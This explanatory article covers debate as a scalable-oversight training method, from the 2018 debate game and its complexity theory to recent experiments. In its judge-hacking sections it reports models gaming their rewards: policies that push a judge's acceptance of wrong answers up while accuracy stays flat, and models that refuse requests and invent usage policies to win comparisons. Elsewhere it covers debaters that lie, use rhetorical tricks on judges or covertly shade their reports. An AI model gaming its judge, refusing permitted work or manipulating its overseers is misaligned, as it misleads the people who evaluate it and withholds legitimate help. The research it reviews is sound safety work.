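# Debate as a training signal for AI systems: rewards for winning, unfamiliar arguments and inspection of the opponent's internals

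## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Debate training teaches AI systems to answer questions whose answers their developers cannot easily check. Two systems, usually copies of one language model, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and a training algorithm uses that verdict as a reward. It adjusts the debaters' weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output) to make the winning behavior more likely in future debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

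Debate is meant for cases where a developer wants to reward good answers but can't easily tell them from bad ones. School arithmetic has an answer key, but a long piece of research, or a program that a human rater has to assess by reading it, may not, and the rater may well be wrong. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge.

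When answers can be checked automatically, developers can use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the model's answer with the correct one and typically gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. RLVR has worked very well for reasoning, but it is hard to apply to tasks whose output nobody can check directly, as Liu, Yu and colleagues note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). For those tasks, developers instead use human ratings or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgement supplies the reward. An RLAIF judge can grade any output, but any of its grades may be wrong.

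Debate training with a model as judge is RLAIF with a second player. The proposer gives and defends an answer, and the critic responds to it, in most set-ups by attacking it. Experimenters measure what the critic adds by comparing debate with a single-player baseline, which is the same set-up without the critic. On tasks with an answer key, RLVR gives them an approximate upper limit.

Some papers call the single-player baseline "consultancy", a term that covers two different setups. In the first, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer to defend, right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make the baseline artificially weak. They use the second setup, in which the proposer argues for the answer it actually gave. Beating only the first kind of consultancy is weaker evidence for a debate protocol.

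### From votes to weights

A policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a question $q$, it assigns each possible answer $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A policy-gradient update samples an answer, takes its reward $r$, and moves the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid q)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make answer $a$ more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline $b$ (a reference level, unrelated to the single-player baseline) and less likely if it scores below it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the difference $r-b$ the advantage. Williams published the rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and *Dialogue Learning With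 Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied it in this form, with one answer and one reward, to a model that learned from a teacher's feedback.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model judge read one debate eight times, because its verdict varies from sample to sample, and five of the eight votes go to the proposer. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, 5/8 or 0.625, and the critic's is the remainder, 0.375. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this rule. Averaging eight votes gives a finer grade than a win or loss and reduces the noise in the reward.

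A reward of 0.625 means little until there is something to compare it with. So the proposer makes four attempts at a single question, each attempt goes through its own debate, and the mean reward serves as the baseline:

| Attempt | Votes for the proposer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 |

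The update makes the third attempt more likely and the first less likely. The other two don't change the weights. The algorithm makes this update without a label identifying which of the four answers was correct.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this family, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which here turns ±0.25 into about ±1.41. The critic learns from the same calculation, but for a fair comparison, each critique must be compared with other critiques of the same answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold the earlier turns of a debate fixed and sample several versions of the turn they want to train.

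### Two players, one sum

The rewards $r$ and $1-r$ always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each gives $r-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12-r$, which add up to zero. For the five-to-three vote above, these are +0.125 and −0.125. The incentives don't change. Every attempt's reward and the group mean both fall by one half, so the last column of the table stays the same.

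The same holds for any baseline that does not depend on the answer, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains: it leaves the expected gradient alone and affects only how noisy the estimate is. The reason takes one line. Averaged over the policy's own answers, a constant $b$ contributes

$$b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

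because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Calling the vote-share rule "zero-sum" is therefore harmless. (Extra penalties, such as the ones Kenton and colleagues impose for over-long critiques, do break the symmetry, since they fall on one player only.)

In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Irving and colleagues took the idea from the programs that mastered Go and chess. Kenton and colleagues have one set of weights play both proposer and critic under different prompts, with roughly half of each training batch going to each role. The two roles receive opposite rewards, but these do not cancel out because they apply to different texts. They change how probable certain answers are under the proposer's prompt and how probable certain critiques are under the critic's prompt. Training for one role can still interfere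 with training for the other, which Kenton and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

Ideally, self-play would settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every such equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training can get close to one, but this second hope has received less attention.

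In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. Real debaters have to learn this from verdicts, one debate at a time. When the theory includes this learning, there are problems on which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems to show that such failures are possible, and they may never arise in ordinary training. But they show that a truthful equilibrium can exist without debaters being able to learn their way to it.

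### A reward for persuading

The reward $r$ in the update formula depends only on the judge's votes, not on whether the answer is true. If a right answer wins 70% of the votes on average against the best critique the opponent can find, while a slick wrong answer wins 40%, training will favour the right answer. But if the judge is swayed by a confident tone and the slick answer wins 80%, the same update will train the proposer to give the wrong answer. Training on the verdict therefore encourages honesty only if honesty is also the most persuasive strategy with that particular judge.

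Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer, do more harm than false negatives, because they teach the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. This seems to understate the harm of false negatives when the baseline is a group mean. If the judge rejects a right answer but accepts the others in its group, the right answer scores below the mean and the update makes it less likely.

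One wrong verdict can lead to more than one mistake by the learner. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees one labelled example after another, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be far more fragile. For any constant $d$ above one, they find problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts force mistakes in proportion to $d$ times $k$. This is again a worst case, but it suggests that a mostly reliable judge may not produce a mostly reliable model.

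### Judge hacking

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, which is the tendency of trained systems to find whatever raises the reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to human judges, whose biases an advanced system might learn to use.

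*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an unusually clear example with no critic involved. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made four attempts at each grade-school mathematics problem, then marked its own attempts without an answer key. Training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of accepted and rejected attempts rather than from a numerical reward. Zhou also checked the attempts against the true answers but kept the results out of training. After two rounds, the model's pass rate by its own marking had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while its true accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. In five-round runs, the pass rate held near 0.9 and accuracy again stayed flat.

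Before training, the model acting as judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, and training raised this to 91%. Since about four in five answers were wrong at the start, accepted wrong answers made up 0.51 of the initial pass rate of 0.72. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answer and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's reward was the cause.

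Zhou had also made the conditions favourable to hacking. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. This left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy, because the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step, the gap shrank to roughly 0.1. With a Gemma model in both roles, three of five training runs showed the inflation.

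Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing cut its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. But this remedy works because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, and debate is meant for judges who can't solve the problems on their own.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found much the same pattern using GRPO and a separate judge with fixed weights. None of its 12 pairings of a small policy with a judge gained more than four points of accuracy on held-out problems. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate for answers to these problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. One accepted answer adds up the drawings of three children, gets every intermediate step right, and then gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Rewarding true correctness raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller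 one no detectable gain, so the judge cannot be the only reason the smaller policy improved so little.

Wang also tested a common assumption, which Kenton and colleagues share, that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted the depth of the hacking better than the size of the gap between judge and policy did. But the 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one had a judge smaller than the policy.

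Arithmetic has an answer key that can expose the problem, but open-ended requests do not. When Liu and colleagues trained models on such requests against judges that reason before they score, the models learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbids it, and add a self-assessment that declares the refusal appropriate. An eight-billion-parameter model that did this beat a much stronger system in around 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by another model. A critic should be able to expose this trick, but its reward also comes from the judge, and trained critics have learned to hack judges too.

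### Debate without training

Much of the research on AI debate does not train any model. In some studies, several models discuss a question and take a majority vote, which may improve the answer but involves no judge or reward. In others, a judge reads a debate and the researchers record whether its verdicts improve. Carro and colleagues ran one such experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single consultant produced no gain. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

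Debate training uses arguments to produce rewards. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can stop once it has stated its answer. Run-time experiments are still relevant to training because they measure how good the verdicts would be at the first update, but they cannot show how well the same judge would do against debaters that have practiced winning its vote over thousands of updates.

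## The 2018 debate game

Many debate experiments assign each debater a side. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed leaves that choice to the debaters. It has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
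5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues also suggest instructing the judge to reward whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". The debaters choose their own answers, so neither is assigned to fool the judge. Two debaters who agree can give the same answer and compete to support it better. A debater may also answer that nobody knows. That answer would win every debate if it needed no defense, so the debater has to defend it against an opponent who tries to show that the question can be settled.

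A trained system can stop at step 2, but Irving described slower options for important questions in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). The system could first play a thousand debates against itself, judged by a model that predicts human verdicts. Or the user could judge a few debates in person and learn the reasons for the answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the opponent running after training and trusts an answer only if the opponent finds no flaw in it. Stopping at step 2 takes less work, but the developer then relies entirely on what training taught the model.

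### One line of argument from a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would probably side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each statement and change sides after the next, so the debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

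A full comparison of destinations would cover beaches, temperatures, the time of year, Hawaii, and the replies to every point. These arguments and replies form a tree. If the debaters had ten sensible options for each statement, six statements would allow a million different debates, of which the judge reads only one.

One debate is evidence about the other possible debates because Bob attacks Alice's answer where he thinks it is weakest, and Alice gives her best defence. If Bob's best attack fails, his other attacks would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who can't evaluate a single move can still tell which of two professionals won by counting the score at the end.

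For this to work, a debater can't change its answer halfway. If Alice responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, since Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. A debater must also be able to win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. Human judges may find this rule strange, because competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. They may also go on believing a moving argument after catching the debater who made it misleading them about something else. The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak clues. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only when the debater has overstated that confidence.

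The inference from one line to the whole tree fails when the opponent is too weak. Irving's example in the interview is a debater who claims that there are no black swans when the world contains exactly one. A perfect opponent would point to it, but a real one may never find it, and the false claim would survive. (Some arguments contain flaws that neither debater can feasibly locate, which is a harder problem.)

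### Lying and refuting lies

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent can refute it with a single fact that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions but not others.

Their hopes for honest equilibria and for training that gets close to one depend on this claim, as does their hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures. Capability matters commercially because developers are less likely to use a method that makes their systems weaker. Debaters could be weaker if arguing well takes more capacity than knowing the answer. Irving and colleagues respond that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so strong systems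 may do it anyway.

Training might not produce honest debaters even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so that one of them can then win by lying again. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by making the current model play against earlier versions of itself. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of past opponents, but its successors did not need one. In 2018 there was no theory to predict whether debate would need one.

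A win-or-lose reward also gives a losing debater a reason to gamble, and a misleading statement may be its best gamble. A Go player who is behind may likewise start a large, risky fight, because losing by many points is no worse than losing by a few. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of that score. This would discourage Alice from gambles that lower her average score. Averaging several votes, as in the five-to-three example above, has a similar effect.

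Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous. The zero-sum rule prevents the debaters from colluding by giving each a reason to expose the other. If the developer instead tried to reward both debaters whenever both were honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward, because the developer has no independent test of honesty.

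Debaters can choose among true arguments even when a debate reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that wants to win but also wants to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. The debater can shade every report slightly in one direction without losing the debate, and the information it passes on this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper does not show that trained debaters do this, but its model implies that honesty at equilibrium, meaning correct verdicts and locally accurate reports, would not determine which facts the judge hears or how a debater frames them.

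### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate could extend a weak judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

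With no debaters, $H$ must answer the question itself, and it can solve the problems in the class P. With one debater, $H$ only has to check a proposed solution $x$. The answer is yes if some solution passes the check:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$$

Problems of this form make up the class NP. A very large sudoku is one example, since it may be hard to fill in but is quick to check.

A second debater adds a reply $y$:

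$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Alice wins if she can find an $x$ that survives every reply $y$. The vacation question has this form if $x$ is her destination, $y$ is any rival destination, and $H$ checks that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. Alice doesn't have to compare her destination with every rival, because Bob will name the best one.

Further turns add further alternations:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

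Each extra turn moves debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy in complexity theory. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the length of the game is limited, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if the description of its state stays small.

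The proof uses the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula of this kind with a polynomial-time $H$. Alice makes the "there exists" moves and Bob makes the "for all" moves, so under optimal play Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying each line of play in turn and reusing the same memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

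### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. As a small example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must halve the range and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses a half to challenge. They repeat this until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
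|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 8–11: 1, 12–15: 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 12–13: 1, 14–15: 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 14: 0, 15: 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too. If she had said six, Bob would have had no winning reply, because every challenge would have led to a number she had classified correctly.

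Doubling the range adds only one round. There are about $10^{60}$ numbers below $2^{200}$, but the debate takes 200 rounds and the judge tests one number at the end.

Bob has a much harder job. If he had challenged 0–7 in the first round, where Alice's count was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. To find the half with the false count, he needs to know how many primes it contains. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly $10^{30}$ steps to count the primes below $2^{200}$, far more than any existing computer could do.

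### What the theorem assumes

The theorem therefore depends on debaters with unlimited computing power who play optimally. It also assumes a judge who is slow but never wrong. In the same example, suppose the judge mistakenly believes that 1 is prime but classifies the other fifteen numbers correctly. Alice can claim seven primes and count 1 as the extra one. When Bob follows her false counts down to that number, the judge rules for Alice. If she gave the true total of six, Bob could steer the debate to 1 himself, and the judge would rule against her. Optimal play before this judge always produces the wrong total.

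In the 2019 interview, Irving described an informal debate about quantum computing in which the human judge misunderstood the question at the beginning. Nobody corrected the misunderstanding, which made it harder for Irving to defend the true answer. He concluded that judges should probably speak during a debate, so that debaters can learn what the judge is thinking. But this could also help a dishonest debater find the judge's weaknesses.

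The theorem also lets the mathematician choose a suitable judge for each problem, while a developer has to work with the people and models available. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest Alice can also choose a plausible random result at every step and reach an extremely unlikely outcome. Bob can repeatedly halve the simulation without finding any single step that is clearly wrong.

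Some easy statistical questions become awkward too. To settle the average height of everyone in the world, the debaters would have to divide the population again and again, as they did with the primes. Irving suggested a shorter method in the interview: Alice states a number $c$, someone picks a person at random, and Alice pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between $c$ and that person's height $X$. If the true average is $\mu$, her expected penalty is

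$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-X)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(X)+(c-\mu)^2,$$

which is smallest when she states the true average. But Irving had no settled method for a claim such as "it feels like rain tomorrow", which might come from a reliable pattern in past weather without any argument that an opponent could take apart.

For reasons like these, Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". They don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but the results give them hope that the models' abilities, rather than the judge's weakness, could limit what debate can achieve.

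Later theory has relaxed some of the assumptions. With the 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols also work for computations that include random steps, and under suitable conditions the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. The debaters must still be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a person could in principle check.

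Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, return to debaters with unlimited computing power and ask how much of a debate the judge needs to read. In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result and the two inputs to that operation. For a computation with about a million operations, this is 23 bits: 20 for the pointer and three for the values. They prove that a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, is enough for essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The judge therefore has very little to read, but a judge who misreads the disputed operation will still give the wrong verdict.

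### Evidence that debaters cannot fake

Some questions involve more material than a judge could take in during a debate, such as a question about a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or about the best article on the internet. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of that material. The debaters may lie in their statements, but the pieces they reveal must be genuine. A debate about whether a tossed coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

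Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge during the debate. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. One pixel each is usually enough, because a debater who hears a false claim about a colour and doesn't use their pixel to disprove it has in effect conceded it. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won, but they ran no formal study.

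Their formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They then fixed its weights and let two players who could see the whole image take turns choosing one pixel to reveal. One player always argued for the correct digit and the other had to lie, whereas in the proposed game both can choose the truth.

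In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move. The judge then chose whichever of the two claimed digits it rated more likely. Irving and colleagues ran separate games for all nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the honest player only if every lie failed. In the harder version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

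| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar commits | Honest player wins, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Commitment made a large difference because it stopped the liar from changing the story as the pixels appeared, much like the rule against switching to Hawaii. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

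In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Irving and colleagues suggest that debate beats showing random pixels because an image probably contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. The liar succeeded mostly with the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, perhaps because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge a black gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

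The players were not trained to debate. They chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game before each move. The search used 10,000 trial continuations per move and scored each with the judge itself. Irving and colleagues describe this as a model of ideal debaters, so the results concern the effect of strong play on this judge and leave open whether players could learn to play that well. The comparison with random pixels also mixes the benefit of competition with the benefit of having an informed player choose the evidence. A baseline with one player choosing every pixel would have separated the two.

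### Judges who already believe the answer

Human judges, unlike a pixel classifier, have opinions about the world. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, nothing Bob says will change the judge's mind. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by whether its conclusion follows. A debate also follows only one line of argument, so Bob's reply may rest on a premise that the judge rejects but neither debater defends, because both accept it. In the 2019 interview, Irving called human biases and inconsistencies the most important reason for concern about debate.

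Irving and colleagues answer that the PSPACE argument implies a threshold of judging ability, above which only the debaters' abilities limit the result. If people fall below it, developers could have several judges vote, give more weight to judges who show less bias, or improve the judges' instructions and training. They could also identify the questions people judge badly and not use debate for them. This is a reasonable research plan, but the PSPACE argument covers only a judge who makes no errors, so it gives no reason to expect that a judge who makes a few consistent errors would be good enough.

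The debaters could also influence the judge's bias. Irving gives the example of experiments in which employers received identical CVs but called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with black-sounding names. One debater could warn the judge to ignore the name, while the other could use it to stir up prejudice. Whether debate helps depends on which is easier.

Recent experiments give some support to the optimistic answer. Carro and colleagues chose their human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the technology in question, and accuracy still rose after the debate. When several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports combining judges. Letting judges talk to one another was riskier. On panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's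 answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did, though the pattern reversed on diverse panels. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, which cost less to use in training than human judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar test in which judges with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 assessed claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single consultant lowered it by 1.3%. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, 15.2%, so debate helped less with the sceptics, who would be the hardest to correct because of belief bias.

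Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well debate resists deliberate manipulation. Each of 369 participants read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early framing meant to influence how participants read the rest. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is an average over debates in which that side was right and debates in which it was wrong, so a debater in training could earn reward by learning the tricks.

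However, it is hard to tell from this result how large the effect would be in debate training. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, which probably made the tricks more effective than average. More importantly, they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Irving and colleagues' defence against manipulation depends on the opponent noticing it and telling the judge.

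## Whether critics raise points the judge would have missed

A critic can improve a judge's verdicts only by raising something the judge would otherwise have overlooked or misjudged. The main reason to expect this from debate is that debaters are rewarded for winning, so they will learn to use any argument that works. A model trained to imitate people, by contrast, will mostly say what people would say.

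### Search and imitation

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares debate with several other methods, including imitative amplification. In that method, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate those answers, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. If training were perfect and continued forever, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

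A tree of people might solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, but every step would still be something a person would think of. Hubinger warns that the method would fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce.

A model that learns from approval could produce arguments that no human would have thought of. Hubinger makes this point about a variant of amplification that rewards the model when a person, assisted by an earlier model, approves of its output. This is an advantage if people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them. The same reasoning applies to debate, because its reward depends on how the judge responds to an argument and not on whether a person would have made it.

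The reward can reinforce an argument only after a debater has made it. Debaters usually start as language models trained on human writing, so their first arguments are mostly familiar ones. If a model makes a certain argument once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand attempts have only about a 10% chance of including it. Training can take a debater beyond what people would say, but it may miss good arguments that the starting model almost never makes.

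Hubinger worries that a model that seeks approval may learn to produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad. Developers will notice if the flaws show up quickly, but if they take years to appear, the method will look better than it is. He also considers it "a very open question" whether honest and helpful debaters would win. An argument with many parts may be harder to defend than a simple one, whether or not it is true, so a false argument could win because it is simpler.

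Hubinger also describes a compromise that trains a model on imitation and a reward at the same time, with debate as one possible source of the reward. Developers could gradually reduce the weight of the reward until only imitation remained, or let the model pursue the reward as long as it stayed close to what the tree of people would say. He expects developers would usually want to finish with imitation, because it is easier to predict what a tree of people would do than what will win a game. But this gives up part of the advantage of search, because imitation discourages arguments that no person would make.

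### What the reward pays for

Suppose a proposer gives a wrong answer, and a judge who reads it without any criticism accepts it with probability 0.7. The table uses invented numbers to show how the critic's response might change that probability. The critic's reward follows the zero-sum rule, so it equals one minus the probability that the judge accepts the answer.

| Critic's response | Judge accepts the wrong answer | Critic's average reward |
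|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Familiar objection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar counterexample that the judge can check | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar false objection, unanswered | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unfamiliar false objection, rebutted | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A critic that imitates people makes the familiar objection, and the judge still accepts the wrong answer half the time. If the critic instead searches for arguments, it may find the counterexample and reduce that rate to one in ten.

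But the false objection earns almost as much reward as the counterexample if nobody answers it. Suppose the training algorithm samples four critiques of this answer: two familiar objections, the counterexample and the false objection. Their mean reward is 0.675. The counterexample scores 0.225 above the mean, the false objection 0.125 above it, and each familiar objection 0.175 below it. The update therefore makes both unfamiliar critiques more likely, including the false one.

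If the proposer rebuts the false objection, the mean drops to 0.525. The counterexample is then 0.375 above the mean and the false objection 0.325 below it, so the update makes the critic more likely to raise the counterexample and less likely to raise the false objection.

The proposer doesn't have to succeed every time. If it rebuts the false objection with probability $p$, the critic's average reward for making that objection is

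$$0.8(1-p)+0.2p = 0.8-0.6p.$$

This is less than the 0.5 for a familiar objection when $p$ is above one half. But a critic with no familiar objection would otherwise stay silent and receive 0.3, so it does better with the false objection as long as $p$ is below five sixths.

The answer in this example is wrong, so even the false objection pushes the judge towards the right verdict. The same trick does harm when the critic uses it on a correct answer, which has no real counterexample. If the judge is as easy to fool in that case, the correct answer earns its proposer only 0.2, and training may teach the proposer to stop giving it.

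The judge's ability to check the counterexample is also essential. Without it, the judge can't tell the counterexample from the false objection, and the two may earn the same reward. Unfamiliar arguments therefore help the judge find the truth only when the judge can check them or the opponent can expose the false ones. (Some arguments are too complex for either, which is a separate problem for debate.)

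### Early model-written critiques

Before anyone trained language models to win debates with critiques, researchers at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. In one example, a story about an unusually quiet king ends by naming him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it takes place in a video game.

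People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked alone. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, and assisted readers found the intended flaw in these 50% more often.

This evidence counts against a strict version of the argument for search. A model that imitates many people can point out a flaw that one reader missed, even if another person would have noticed it. The judge in a debate is also one reader with limited time, so a critic can be useful without superhuman ideas.

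But imitation may leave some of a model's knowledge unused. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models, which suggests that even large models can detect flaws that they don't state. A reward for winning could train a critic to state them, though the experiment did not test this.

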